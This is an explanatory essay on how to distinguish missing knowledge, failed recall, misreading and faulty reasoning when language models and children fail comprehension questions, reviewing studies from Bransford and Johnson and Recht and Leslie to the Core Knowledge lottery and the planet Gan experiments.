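# Telling missing knowledge from missing reasoning when AI models fail to understand a text

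## What a model needs in order to understand a text

Reading comprehension is the ability to work out what a text means, including what its writer left unsaid. Teachers measure it with comprehension tasks, in which readers answer questions about a text, and AI researchers give the same tasks to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A wrong answer can have several causes. Psychologists and education researchers have worked for decades on telling these causes apart in people, and AI researchers have more recently started working on the same problem in models.

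In the sentence "With one out and a runner on third, Ruiz flied out to deep center, and the crowd cheered," if Ruiz plays for the home team, the crowd is cheering a run that the sentence never mentions. Ruiz hit the ball high and a fielder caught it, so Ruiz was out. But the rules of baseball allow a runner to set off for the next base once a fielder has caught the ball, and the throw from deep center is very long, so the runner on third was able to run home and score. To work this out, a reader needs to know the rule, which is background knowledge (what a text takes for granted and the reader must bring to it). The reader must then combine the rule with the runner's position and the long throw to draw an inference, a conclusion that the text does not state.

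### Four routes to the same wrong answer

Suppose that a model answers, "They were applauding a good catch."

The model may lack the rule, which is a knowledge gap. If it learned in training only that a caught ball puts the batter out, the catch is the only event that could explain the cheering, so its answer is a reasonable guess.

The error could also be a recall failure, where the model has learned the rule but does not retrieve it. If asked directly whether a runner may advance after a catch, the same model would answer yes and explain how, but its answer about Ruiz does not use the rule.

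In a reading failure, the model loses track of or misreads the part of the text that matters. If it loses track of the runner on third, there is nobody to score. If it reads "one out" as "two out", Ruiz becomes the third out, and a catch for the third out ends the inning with no run. Either mistake makes the answer wrong, even if the model makes no others.

In a reasoning failure, the model has the text and all the facts it needs but combines them incorrectly. It might mention the runner, state the rule, and then conclude that since Ruiz was out, the applause must have been for the fielder. *MemFail* (2026), a test of software that stores facts for a model to look up later, includes an example about an invented character, Eldra, who has a bookmark habit that applies only in autumn. The software stored that condition and retrieved it for a question about March, but the model answered "maybe"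 and speculated about leftover bookmarks. A lenient grader might call that caution, so labelling an error a reasoning failure takes some judgment even when the model clearly had the facts.

A marker who sees only the answer about the good catch takes off the same point in all four cases, so telling them apart requires more evidence than the answer. In *The Effects of Knowledge Availability and Knowledge Accessibility on Coherence*, Barnes, Dennis and Haefele-Kalvaitis (1996) taught children invented facts about a planet called Gan, then told them a story set there. They paired each inference question with a memory test. This let them separate what they called premise failures, where the child had lost part of the story, from integration failures, where the child had both the story and the fact but did not connect them. These are older names for the reading and reasoning failures in the Ruiz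 example.

Evaluators of AI models often use coarser categories. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025), a language-model judge compares a wrong answer with a correct one from a stronger reasoner and labels the error as reasoning, knowledge, both or unclear. There is no label for recall failures. If a wrong answer omits the rule about runners, the judge can detect the omission but can't tell from the answer whether the model lacked the rule or failed to recall it.

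### The sentences and the situation

Much of this research builds on the psychologist Walter Kintsch's account of comprehension, set out notably in *The role of knowledge in discourse comprehension* (1988). As Graesser and Zwaan summarise it, a reader represents a text at three levels. The surface code is the exact wording, which people usually keep only for the latest clause. The textbase is the stated meaning of the sentences, plus the few inferences needed to connect them. The situation model is the reader's mental picture of the people and events in the text and how they relate. Building it generally means combining the textbase with background knowledge, so a reader without that knowledge can take in every word of the Ruiz sentence and still be unable to answer.

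The textbase for the Ruiz sentence includes one out, a runner on third, a fielder catching Ruiz's ball in deep center, and people cheering. A reader can answer "Where was the runner?" from the textbase alone, but needs a situation model to explain the cheering. In that model, the fielder is far from home plate and the runner leaves third as the ball lands in the glove.

In *Comprehension*, Kintsch and Rawson use a school text about the heart as an example. Two of its sentences explain that blood can flow from the atria down into the ventricles through valves, which open in one direction like trapdoors. To understand this, a reader has to supply the heart's layout (two halves, each with an upper and a lower chamber) from memory or from earlier in the text. A reader who does not supply it may still have a correct textbase. They could recite the two sentences and even report that they were about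 valves, but could not make correct inferences about how the heart works.

Inferences differ in how much outside knowledge they need. From "Fred parked the car. He locked the door", readers conclude that Fred locked the car door because they know that cars have doors. If a text says that Fred is taller than Mary and Mary is taller than Tim, readers can conclude that Fred is taller than Tim without knowing anything else about them. Kintsch and Rawson call the first inference knowledge-based and the second text-based. A tester who wants to rule out knowledge gaps can therefore ask for text-based inferences, or rely on facts that nearly everyone knows. In *Inferencing Skill and Attentional Control Account for the Connection Between Reading Comprehension*, Kim (2021) gave American first-graders a test that included an item about a girl who tries on last year's dress and cannot wear it. Most six-year-olds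 know that children grow, so a child who cannot explain why the dress doesn't fit probably failed for some reason other than missing knowledge.

Kintsch and Rawson also argue that skilled adults do most of this without reasoning in any ordinary sense. People who are told that a turtle sat on a log and a fish swam under the log can picture the turtle above the fish. They could work this out from a rule about "above" and "under", but they rarely need to. They need deliberate effort when the subject is unfamiliar, and then even retrieving what they know can be hard.

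The line between knowledge and reasoning is blurred because it depends on the reader. A baseball fan has seen hundreds of fly balls to deep center with a runner on third and probably remembers the whole pattern, including the run, so answering the Ruiz question is close to pure recall. A newcomer who learned the rule this morning has to work out the answer in steps. A language model whose training text included thousands of game reports is in the same position as the fan, so a correct answer about Ruiz is weak evidence that it can reason from the rules of an unfamiliar game.

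### Knowing every word and not understanding

The best-known demonstration that understanding a text takes more than its words is a 1972 study by the psychologists John Bransford and Marcia Johnson. InThinking's *Bransford and Johnson (1972)*, a teaching summary, describes one of its experiments. Fifty-two people heard a recorded passage that begins "The procedure is actually quite simple" and then mentions arranging things into groups, going elsewhere if there are no facilities, and not doing too many things at once. Eighteen had read beforehand that the passage would be about washing clothes, 17 learned this only after hearing it, and 17 never learned it. Everyone rated how well they had understood the passage, from 1 to 7, and then wrote down all they could remember. Two judges scored what they wrote against a list of 18 ideas.

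*The Influence of Prior Knowledge on Memory* (Brod, Werkle-Bergner and Shing, 2013) describes experiments in which listeners who knew a passage's topic in advance understood and remembered more than listeners who were never told the topic. Across the experiments, context given after the passage did not have the same effect as context given before it.

As Brod and colleagues point out, the listeners already knew about laundry, and the cue only gave them access to that knowledge. In the terms of the Ruiz example, the uncued listeners had a recall failure. Yet people often cite this experiment, along with a 1988 study of schoolchildren reading about baseball, as proof that comprehension depends on what readers know.

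Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn's *Some context on context* reprints another passage from the same study, about balloons that might pop, a closed window that would block the sound, and an instrument string that could break. It makes sense with a picture of a man serenading a woman in a high window through a loudspeaker held up by balloons. This passage works differently because Bransford and Johnson invented the scene, so nobody could have had it in memory. Listeners without the picture had something much nearer to a knowledge gap. Yet the listeners baffled by either passage knew all the words and remembered little, so telling the two conditions apart requires information about what people knew beforehand.

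### Available and accessible knowledge

Memory researchers had names for this distinction before the laundry experiment. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, read lists of up to 48 words to 929 high-school students, announcing a category before each word or group of words, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". Half the students then wrote down the words they remembered without help, and the other half did so with the category names in front of them. On the longest list, with one word to a category, the names raised recall by nearly 20 words, or 126%. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated that lucky guesses from the category names would account for less than a tenth of even the smallest reliable gain on any list. The students had the missing words in memory but could not recall them unaided.

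Barnes and colleagues define availability and accessibility in the way that best suits reading. Knowledge is available if a person can retrieve it under at least some conditions. It is more or less accessible depending on how quickly it comes to mind and in how many contexts. Koriat (2000) uses the example of an acquaintance's name that a person can't recall now but remembers later. The name is available but temporarily inaccessible. Speed matters because a reader who needs several seconds to recall the rule about runners may go on to the next sentence first and never make the inference.

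### Where a language model keeps its facts

A language model can get the facts it needs from its weights or from its prompt. The weights are a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. In the process they come to store many facts, which researchers call the model's parametric knowledge. The prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it, including the passage and the question. An evaluator can supply the rule about runners without retraining the model by typing it above the Ruiz sentence. Checking whether the rule was already in the weights is harder, because they contain no list of facts to consult, so evaluators mostly have to judge from the model's answers.

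A model can answer straight away, or it can first write a chain of thought, text in which it works through the problem. Users can ask for one in the prompt, and developers train reasoning models to write long ones before answering. For Ruiz, the chain might state that there is a runner and one out, that runners may advance after a catch, that the throw is long, and that a run therefore scored. Each sentence becomes part of the text from which the model continues, so a chain can help the model recall a stored fact and can also keep the intermediate steps available while the model combines them. When a model fails without a chain of thought and succeeds with one, the original failure may therefore have been in recall or in reasoning.

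Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often it is recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models on them, with and without what they call thinking, a term that covers both chains of thought requested in the prompt and those of reasoning models. Each model had eight attempts at every question. If *g*(*q*) is the share of a model's gradable answers to question *q* that were correct, their two definitions are:

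- The model encodes a fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that reproduce the original Wikipedia context up to the point where the fact appears. The model must do this without thinking, so that it cannot deduce a fact it never stored.
- The model knows a fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 on all four of a set of plain questions, two in each direction. One direction might ask where the band Oasis played its first gig, and the other which band first played at that club.

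"Encoded" here is close in meaning to "available", and "known" is close to "accessible". In February 2026, Calderon and colleagues reported that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the strongest models, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without thinking. With thinking, models recalled 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but did not know directly.

Requiring four correct answers out of four is strict and makes recall look worse than a looser rule would. Using Wikipedia also inflates the encoding figure, because developers are likely to give it priority in training data. A text that assumes knowledge of one village's customs or one company's procedures could still expose many knowledge gaps. The plain questions also came without a passage to read, and a passage might help a model recall a fact or distract it. Even so, the results show that a strong model's failure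 to produce a fact is poor evidence that the fact is missing.

### Why the cause matters

Each failure calls for a different repair. Calderon and colleagues recommend larger models or broader training data for facts that a model never encoded. For recall failures, they suggest thinking and further training after the model's initial training on text. A user can also fill a knowledge gap by putting the fact in the prompt, but that may not help with a reasoning failure. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) reports tests in which models received facts that conflicted with what they had learned, and some still reached wrong answers after using every needed fact in their reasoning. For a reading failure, a shorter passage or a model that keeps better track of long ones would help more than adding facts.

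Forecasts of a model's progress also depend on why it fails. Two models might each score 70% on a comprehension task. One lacks facts that wider training data would supply. The other has every fact it needs but combines them badly, so the same data would barely change its score, and it would have to reason better to improve. Calderon and colleagues conclude from their results that future gains in factual accuracy may depend less on scale and more on methods that help models use what they already encode. That prediction is about recall failures, so it applies to comprehension tasks only to the extent that recall failures cause the errors there.

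## How much of readers' comprehension comes from knowledge

Many claims about knowledge and reading go back to the baseball study that people cite alongside the laundry experiment. Recht and Leslie (1988), in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, asked whether poor readers who know a subject do better on a text about it than good readers who don't. They chose baseball because they thought children's knowledge of it might have little to do with their reading ability.

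### The baseball study

All 624 seventh- and eighth-graders at a Wisconsin middle school took a multiple-choice test of baseball knowledge. Their teachers read it aloud so that poor readers would not lose marks for their reading. Recht and Leslie then sorted 64 of the children into four groups of 16 by reading ability and baseball knowledge. Good readers had scored above the 70th percentile on a standard comprehension test and poor readers below the 30th. The same cut-offs on the baseball test separated high from low knowledge.

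Each child silently read a 625-word account of half an inning between the Milwaukee Brewers and the Detroit Tigers, in five parts. After each part the child moved wooden players around a model field to act out the play, and retold it aloud. The examiner then chatted with the child about school, to interfere with whatever was still in short-term memory. Finally the child summarised the whole half inning and sorted 22 of its sentences by importance. To score the retellings and summaries, Recht and Leslie divided the passage into 197 ideas, each roughly a verb and its noun, and counted how many the child produced. The group averages were:

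| Group | Re-enactment (correct moves, out of 40) | Retelling (ideas, out of 197) | Summary (ideas, out of 197) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good readers, high knowledge | 31.4 | 131.5 | 35.3 |
| Poor readers, high knowledge | 27.5 | 113.8 | 30.4 |
| Good readers, low knowledge | 18.8 | 68.4 | 14.5 |
| Poor readers, low knowledge | 13.9 | 48.4 | 12.8 |

Poor readers who knew baseball retold far more of the passage than good readers who didn't. Knowledge had a statistically significant effect on every measure. Reading ability had no significant effect overall and did not interact with knowledge, so there was no sign that knowledge helped one kind of reader more than the other. Recht and Leslie concluded that knowledge can make up for generally low reading ability, and that among children who knew little about baseball, the good readers "were no more capable of recall or summarization" than the poor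 ones.

### Did reading ability matter?

In *Some context on context*, Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn object that this reads too much into a null result, since failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there is none. Groups of 16 can reveal a huge effect, such as that of baseball knowledge, but can miss a modest one. Recht and Leslie also removed the weakest readers from the comparison by leaving out poor readers whose vocabulary scores fell below the 30th percentile, to avoid children who had trouble recognising words.

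The published numbers support the objection. Recht and Leslie tested the effect of reading ability on all eight measures together. When the result narrowly missed significance (F(8, 53) = 1.94, p about 0.07), they did not report a test for each measure, but their published averages and error terms are enough to calculate those tests. On the retelling, good readers led poor readers by about 19 ideas, while high-knowledge children led low-knowledge children by 64. The 19-idea gap gives F(1, 60) ≈ 7.2, where F compares the gap between groups with the variation within them. If ability made no difference, a gap that large would occur less than one time in a hundred. The re-enactment gives F ≈ 9.6, which stays significant even after correcting for testing eight measures separately. The gap in the summaries could easily be chance. Reading ability therefore probably helped, though on the retelling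 it helped less than a third as much as knowledge.

Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn go too far the other way when they conclude that the groups did not differ in reading skill and that the study is uninformative about which factor matters more. They judge the gaps by whether the groups' standard deviations overlap. But a standard deviation measures the spread among individual children, and the uncertainty in an average of 16 children is only a quarter of that. The good and poor readers were also at least 40 percentile points apart on the comprehension test. The absence of children with weak vocabularies is an advantage for studying understanding separately from the ability to read words.

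The passage may also have favoured knowledge because it was easy. It was written at about an early fifth-grade level, two or three years below the grade of the children who read it. The literacy researcher Timothy Shanahan called the study a one-off that used a single text. In *Prior Knowledge, Or He Isn't Going to Pick on the Baseball Study*, Shanahan (2020) later agreed with a commenter that, with such an easy passage, the children's comprehension probably differed only because their knowledge did.

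Natalie Wexler, a journalist whose book *The Knowledge Gap* helped to make Recht and Leslie's baseball study famous, disputes the criticism that it is a one-off. In *Clearing Up Misconceptions About "the Baseball Study"*, she cites a count by Dan Reynolds, Courtney Hattan and their colleagues of 19 baseball studies between 1978 and 2018. But Bokhove (2024) notes in *Primary reading research* that only one of them used Recht and Leslie's measures, and that study's subjects were 45 boys in a dropout-prevention programme.

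Reynolds and Hattan complain that baseball texts mostly test jargon, such as "a can of corn" for a fly ball to the outfield. Wexler answers that newspapers and textbooks are full of jargon too, and that knowledge has similar effects with texts on the circulatory system or the Vietnam War. This answer seems right, and it also partly addresses the worry about gender (boys made up 22 of Recht and Leslie's 32 high-knowledge children and 10 of the 32 others). But it doesn't address the statistical objection. Wexler also concedes that baseball knowledge might not help a poor reader understand a PhD dissertation on baseball, which amounts to saying that reading ability matters once the text is hard.

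Despite all this, knowledge still has a large effect on comprehension, but the claim that reading ability hardly matters does not hold up. Bokhove cites a 2021 review by Smith and colleagues, which found that knowledge only partly makes up for weak reading. Wexler's own summary of that review, in *Yes, There Is Evidence that Building Knowledge Boosts Reading Comprehension*, adds that it does so better when children recall a text than when they draw inferences from it. Retelling and summarising mostly reward memory for what a passage states, so a child could do well on both without inferring something like the run that scored on Ruiz's fly ball.

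### Soccer experts and inference

Schneider, Körkel and Weinert (1989), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge and Memory Performance*, measured inference. Their first study involved 576 German children in grades 3, 5 and 7. The researchers used a 13-item quiz to divide the children into soccer experts and novices, and a test of verbal aptitude to divide each group again. The children then listened twice to a story about a young player's big match while following a written copy, so weak decoding is unlikely to have held them back. In places, the story left out important information for the children to infer. It also contained contradictions, such as a fast player who is later described as slow.

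Among fifth-graders, soccer experts with high verbal aptitude answered 2.25 of three inference questions correctly on average, and those with low aptitude answered 2.49. Novices averaged 1.36 with high aptitude and 1.48 with low. Aptitude made no significant difference to inference in any grade. It did help seventh-graders spot the contradictions, a task that did not always require soccer knowledge.

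Schneider and colleagues noted that a three-question test is crude, and that dividing children into "high" and "low" aptitude discards information, which makes a real effect of aptitude easier to miss. In a second study, of 185 children, they used longer memory tests and repeated the analysis with each child's exact scores. Aptitude typically accounted for 1–3% of the variation in results, while soccer knowledge usually accounted for more than 25%. This is better evidence than the baseball study provides that general ability adds little when the topic is familiar and the text is easy.

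Schneider and colleagues were careful to keep that last condition. They contrast their results with a 1981 experiment by Bransford and colleagues, in which fifth-graders read a harder text about robots, a subject none of them knew well. The more able children were clearly better at using what they knew to draw inferences. The less able children could do it too, but did not do so spontaneously. Even soccer knowledge cannot fully substitute for ability. In Schneider and Bjorklund's *Expertise, aptitude, and strategic remembering* (1992), children sorted and recalled items, some related to soccer, and soccer experts with high IQs still recalled more than those with low IQs.

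The inference scores also don't show why readers got a question right or wrong. Experts may have answered by remembering similar matches. A novice who got the same question wrong may not have known the rule, or may have learned it from the story and failed to apply it.

### How little knowledge is too little

In *How Much Knowledge Is Too Little?*, O'Reilly, Wang and Sabatini (2019) found that some gains in knowledge help comprehension more than others. They tested 3,534 high-school students on their background knowledge of ecology, then on their comprehension of the same subject, and analysed the scores with broken-line regression.

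Ordinary linear regression draws one straight line through the data, so it assumes that a given gain in knowledge goes with the same gain in comprehension everywhere. Broken-line regression draws two lines that meet at a breakpoint. If *x* is a student's knowledge score, *y* the predicted comprehension score and *c* the breakpoint, then:

- Up to the breakpoint, *y* = *a* + *b*₁*x*.
- Beyond it, *y* = *a* + *b*₁*c* + *b*₂(*x* − *c*).

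The method estimates the two slopes, *b*₁ and *b*₂, and the breakpoint, *c*, by finding the values that give the smallest errors. In the ecology data, the standardised slope (β) was 0.18 below the breakpoint and 0.81 above it. A student one standard deviation ahead of another in knowledge would therefore be expected to score only 0.18 standard deviations higher in comprehension if both were below the breakpoint, but 0.81 higher if both were above it.

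The threshold can make test scores misleading. In a class where every student is below it, those who know a little more ecology would score barely better than the rest. Their teacher might conclude that knowledge isn't the problem, when the whole class could lack the knowledge it needs. If the teacher then spends a week on new terms and scores don't improve, that may seem to confirm the conclusion, though the students may still know too little for the added knowledge to help. A strong reader who is below the threshold can also look like a weak reader.

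This threshold could be an artifact of the tests or the analysis. If the lowest-scoring students were guessing on either test, their scores would be partly noise, which would flatten the line at that end whatever the true relationship between knowledge and comprehension. Two joined lines also fit a smooth upward curve quite well, so the breakpoint may not mark a sudden change in how students read. It is also specific to these two tests and this topic, and can't be assumed to apply to a text about another topic, such as the Civil War. O'Reilly and colleagues found that knowledge of some words, including "ecosystem" and "habitat", was better than knowledge of others at predicting who fell below the threshold. A short vocabulary check might therefore be enough to warn a teacher that a text is too hard for a student.

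### Broad knowledge and reading scores

A general reading test covers many topics, so expertise in one of them won't help a student much. The psychologist Daniel Willingham and E. D. Hirsch, the English professor who devised the Core Knowledge curriculum, argue that high scorers are mostly people who know something about nearly everything. In their example from the US national reading test for fourth-graders, a mouse stares at light coming through stained glass and holds his handkerchief over his heart. The passage doesn't say that the mouse finds the light beautiful, or that people make such gestures when something moves them. A child who doesn't know what the gesture means can understand both actions but miss the connection between them.

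In *Rediscovering Knowledge as the Key to Reading*, Willingham and Hirsch (2026) cite a study of high-school students in which reading scores correlated at 0.68 with scores on a battery of broad knowledge tests, after controlling for IQ. To control for IQ, researchers remove the part of each student's two scores that IQ would predict, then correlate what is left. A correlation of 0.68 is very strong for two different kinds of test. Squaring it gives 0.46, so nearly half of the remaining variation in reading scores is associated with variation in knowledge.

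Willingham and Hirsch write that differences in reading scores are "largely due to knowledge", but a correlation can't establish that. Good readers read more and learn things by reading, so some of the influence must run from reading to knowledge. Curious children, or children whose parents take them to museums and talk to them at dinner, may gain in both knowledge and reading without either causing the other. Controlling for IQ removes only the influence of what the IQ test measures. Jill Barshay, an education reporter, makes much the same objection in KQED's *Why the Buzz Around Teaching Facts to Boost Reading is Bigger* (2025), pointing out that giving children more knowledge might not improve their reading.

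The baseball, soccer and ecology studies share a weakness because they compared children who already differed in knowledge. A child who knows the infield fly rule probably likes baseball, and may try harder with a story about it. Measuring the effect of knowledge itself requires teaching it to some children and not others, preferably chosen at random.

### The Core Knowledge lottery

Nine charter schools in Colorado came close to doing this. They teach science, history and other subjects using Core Knowledge's grade-by-grade sequence of topics. They had more applicants than places, so they admitted kindergartners by lottery. Grissmer, White and colleagues (2023), in *A Kindergarten Lottery Evaluation of Core Knowledge Charter Schools*, followed 2,310 applicants from 14 lotteries. Because chance decided who won, winners and losers should have been alike at the start.

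Winning a place raised reading scores in grades 3 to 6 by 0.24 standard deviations. Only about half of the winners enrolled. Assuming the rest gained nothing, the estimated effect of attending is about twice as large, 0.47. Education Next's *How Building Knowledge Boosts Literacy and Learning* (2024), by the same researchers, converts this to the 16 percentile points that Willingham and Hirsch quote. Most reading programmes have much smaller effects, which tend to fade.

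The problem is that roughly 36% of the children did not complete every test through grade 6, and lottery losers dropped out of the data more often than winners. To correct for this, Grissmer and colleagues excluded the four lotteries with the most uneven dropout. They also excluded the youngest applicants, whose parents often hold them back a year. Each step has a rationale, but the researchers had also registered an analysis in advance, which prevents anyone from choosing, even unwittingly, the method that gives the most pleasing answer. Arnold Ventures' *Long-Term Follow Up of a Randomized Controlled Trial* reports that in this analysis the effect on English scores in grade 6, the main outcome, was 0.04 and not statistically significant. The effect was 0.09 in grade 4, also not significant, and 0.12 in grade 5, which was significant.

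Arnold Ventures, a foundation that helped fund the work, considers the trial well conducted and calls the grade 4 and 5 results suggestive. Its figures appear to compare everyone who won a place with everyone who lost, so the comparable figure is 0.24 rather than 0.47. Even doubling 0.04 to allow for winners who never enrolled gives an average student a gain of about three percentile points. Sixteen points is therefore best treated as the top of a wide range. Willingham is also one of the study's ten authors, although he and Hirsch warn against relying too heavily on a single study.

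When the working paper came out, Barshay raised other doubts in the Hechinger Report's *Inside the latest reading study that everyone is talking about* (2023). She points out that the lottery assigned children to schools, and schools differ in more than their curriculum. The claim that Core Knowledge could close the gap between rich and poor children rested on 16 students at one school. Barshay also observes that the full advantage was there in grade 3 and did not grow afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' suggestion that comprehension and knowledge keep improving each other. Her objection that half of the lottery winners went to other schools is weaker, because the 0.24 figure still counts them as winners.

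Wexler, in *Is the "Buzz" About Knowledge Justified by the Evidence (Part 1)?*, defends the study with an account from Thomas White, one of its authors, who visited the schools many times. According to White, their teachers were less experienced and lower-paid than those in ordinary public schools, but committed to the Core Knowledge approach. This makes it less likely that better teachers explain the result. But the result, whatever its true size, comes from unusually devoted schools.

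### Teaching knowledge or teaching strategies

Schools can also improve comprehension scores by teaching strategies such as summarising a paragraph, asking oneself questions or checking whether the text still makes sense. This teaching works quickly, and most trials last only weeks. In a comment on Shanahan's post, Willingham called the evidence that it helps "enormous and convincing". He and Shanahan disagree mainly about how long it should last. Willingham suggested that two weeks might be enough, perhaps repeated in three successive grades, while Shanahan favoured six weeks. Willingham knew of no evidence that practising strategies for much longer brings any further benefit.

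The size of the benefit depends a good deal on the test. Education Research Report's *Reading Comprehension Strategy Interventions for Struggling Readers* (2025) carries the abstract of an analysis of 52 studies, which found that teaching more strategies was not necessarily better and that no single strategy was best. According to EdCentral's summary of the analysis, lessons on finding the main idea raised comprehension by 1.07 standard deviations, while lessons combining inference with text structure lowered it by 0.61. A few weeks of lessons are unlikely to have done that much harm, so the individual estimates must be rough. Strategy studies also often use tests that the researchers wrote themselves, on which gains tend to be much larger than on the standardised tests that states give, so the 1.07 does not mean that strategy lessons helped several times as much as the Core Knowledge schools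 did. The analysis also found that strategy lessons worked better when teachers taught background knowledge alongside them.

Knowledge takes longer to show up in test scores. Sonia Cabell and colleagues ran two trials of Core Knowledge lessons for kindergartners, which Education Research Report's *Impact of a Content-Rich Literacy Curriculum on Kindergarteners* (2025) summarises. They randomly assigned 47 schools either to replace their usual read-aloud time with units on subjects such as plants and farming or to start the lessons later. KQED reports that children who had the lessons did better on the words and topics they had studied, but no better on general tests of vocabulary and listening comprehension. Shanahan commented that children who hear about penguins will naturally do better than children who hear about walruses if the test is about penguins.

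Longer programmes have done somewhat better. James Kim of Harvard gave about 1,000 children in North Carolina special science and social studies lessons in first and second grade, without changing their reading instruction. Their state reading scores were modestly higher than the comparison group's in third grade and remained higher in fourth, although the pandemic had forced Kim to drop many of the lessons. Wexler also points to a study of almost 9,000 children in a low-income district, where a curriculum called Bookworms had an effect of 0.26 by fifth grade, after three years. But an English trial of a curriculum modelled on Core Knowledge found no overall effect on seven- to nine-year-olds after one year. Wexler says that many pupils dropped out of the trial and that the teachers often lacked the knowledge they were supposed to teach.

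Willingham and Hirsch expect a school that switches to a knowledge-rich curriculum to wait three years or more for better scores on standardised tests. Nobody knows which topics the next test will cover, so children have to learn a little about many topics before they are likely to know something about the ones that come up. Wexler, in *Reading Comprehension Studies Can Mislead Us About What Works*, uses the same reasoning against a recent meta-analysis by Hansford and colleagues, in which no study of knowledge-building lasted more than 45 weeks. The argument is plausible, but it can also be used to dismiss any disappointing result from a short trial. The case for large gains then depends on a few long studies, the best known of which is the Colorado lottery study.

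Shanahan wants schools to build knowledge too, so long as it doesn't displace reading instruction. He worries more than the others about readers who meet a text they aren't prepared for, or one that contradicts what they believe. Students reading about physics, for instance, often hold on to a mistaken idea of how objects move and misread the passage to fit it. Shanahan and his wife have been working through classic books in fields they never studied, and he credits reading strategies for their progress. Wexler replies that they both have doctorates, so they bring a lot of knowledge to any book.

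The most direct test would be to teach children some facts, then see whether they understand a text that depends on them. Willingham recalled in 2020 that a few researchers had tried this and failed. He suspected that an hour's lesson leaves new facts too weakly connected to what a person already knows to help much in reading. If so, the children had the facts available in memory but not accessible while reading, and a quiz right after the lesson might not have revealed the difference.

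## Teaching children the facts first, then testing their inferences

One way to avoid the problem Willingham describes is to test the facts again after the children have finished with the text. Barnes and colleagues did this in their planet Gan experiments and scored each child only on questions whose facts the child could still recall. They also invented the facts, so no child could start out knowing more about Gan than the others, the way a soccer fan knows more about soccer.

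The researchers teach every child the same facts and check that each child has learned them. They then count only the questions whose facts the child still remembers, and sort the remaining failures by cause.

### Learning about Gan

The first experiment involved 51 children aged 6 to 15. An experimenter read out 20 facts about Gan, one every five seconds. For example, canaries on Gan say "moo", the rivers and ponds contain orange juice, bears have bright blue fur, and turtles have ice skates on their feet.

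The children then took a picture test. For the turtle fact, the child had to pick a turtle on ice skates from four pictures. In a later version of the test, the other three showed an ordinary turtle, a turtle on roller skates and a duck on ice skates, so a vague memory of skates was not enough. After a wrong choice, the experimenter repeated the fact and tested it again later, until the child had chosen correctly for all 20 facts. Even the six- and seven-year-olds got an average of 16 or 17 right the first time.

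Picking out a picture is easier than recalling a fact unaided, so in a second experiment, with 96 children of the same ages, the researchers added a spoken test before the story. They asked questions such as "What are the turtles on Gan like?" and retaught any fact that a child missed.

The children then worked through a ten-episode story about a boy and a girl called Dack and Tane. In the first experiment, they spent 90 seconds on visual illusions after each episode, to take their minds off the last few lines, and then answered questions about the episode. After the story, the experimenter asked about all 20 facts again.

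### The turtle and the blue coats

In the eighth episode the weather turns cold. Dack and Tane put on coats made of bear fur, the path ices over, and they keep falling down. They see two turtles ahead, and Dack sighs that he wishes he were a turtle.

A child who thinks of turtles on Earth will find this wish strange. The wish makes sense once the child remembers that turtles on Gan have ice skates. Barnes and colleagues call this a coherence inference, which supplies a missing link needed to make sense of part of the story. Working out why the crowd cheered Ruiz's fly ball is also a coherence inference.

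The coats allow an elaborative inference, which adds detail that a child doesn't need to follow the story. The coats come from bears, and bears on Gan are blue, so the coats must be blue. Both inferences combine one fact about Gan with one piece of the story, but they differ in what they do for the reader.

The experimenter tested both inferences with indirect questions. For the coherence inference, the experimenter asked, "What did Dack wish?" A good answer was that he wished he had ice skates, or that he wished he were a turtle because turtles have them. For the elaborative inference, the experimenter asked, "What did Dack and Tane take out of their bags?", and the child had to mention that the coats were blue. If an answer was incomplete, the experimenter said, "Tell me more about that."

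But "their coats" is a good answer to the second question. A child who had pictured blue coats might see no reason to mention the colour, even when asked for more, so the elaborative scores probably understate what the children inferred. The turtle question has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since Dack did wish to be a turtle.

### Scoring one child by hand

Barnes and colleagues scored inferences by what is now often called conditional accuracy:

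conditional accuracy = correct inferences whose facts the child still recalls ÷ all inference questions whose facts the child still recalls

Suppose that a girl hears a shorter story with six coherence questions, and that her results are as follows.

| Question | Recalls the fact afterwards | Recalls the relevant part of the story | Draws the inference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the turtle) | Yes | Yes | No | Reasoning failure |
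| 2 | No | Yes | No | Not counted |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | Reading failure |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct |

Her ordinary score is 3 out of 6, or .50. Conditional accuracy excludes question 2 because she has forgotten the fact it depends on, so her score on that measure is 3 out of 5, or .60. Of the two remaining errors, the one on question 5 is a premise failure, because she forgot part of the story. The one on the turtle question is an integration failure, because she repeated Dack's wish and later remembered the skates but never connected the two.

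This classification doesn't include recall failures. The girl remembered the skates when the experimenter asked what turtles on Gan are like, but she may not have thought of them when Dack made his wish. If so, her "reasoning failure" was a recall failure, which can't be detected from the table.

### Equal knowledge, unequal inference

If younger children understand less only because they know less, then giving everyone the same knowledge should remove the difference between ages. In the first experiment it did not:

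| Age | Facts recalled after the story (of 20) | Coherence inferences | Elaborative inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | 18.7 | .33 | .11 |
| 8–9 | 18.0 | .50 | .29 |
| 10–11 | 19.3 | .67 | .36 |
| 12–13 | 19.0 | .66 | .41 |
| 14–15 | 19.4 | .81 | .66 |

The inference columns give conditional accuracy. Memory for the facts did not differ reliably with age, yet the oldest children drew more than twice as many coherence inferences as the youngest. Forgotten facts explained few of the failures. The child had forgotten only the fact in 5% of them, and both the fact and the relevant part of the story in another 6%.

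Among six- and seven-year-olds, 72% of the remaining coherence failures were reading failures. Reading failures fell from 4.6 per child in the youngest group to 1.0 in the oldest, while reasoning failures fell only from 1.8 to 0.9. About four-fifths of the improvement with age therefore came from older children losing less of the story. For elaborative inferences, though, about two-thirds of the improvement came from fewer reasoning failures.

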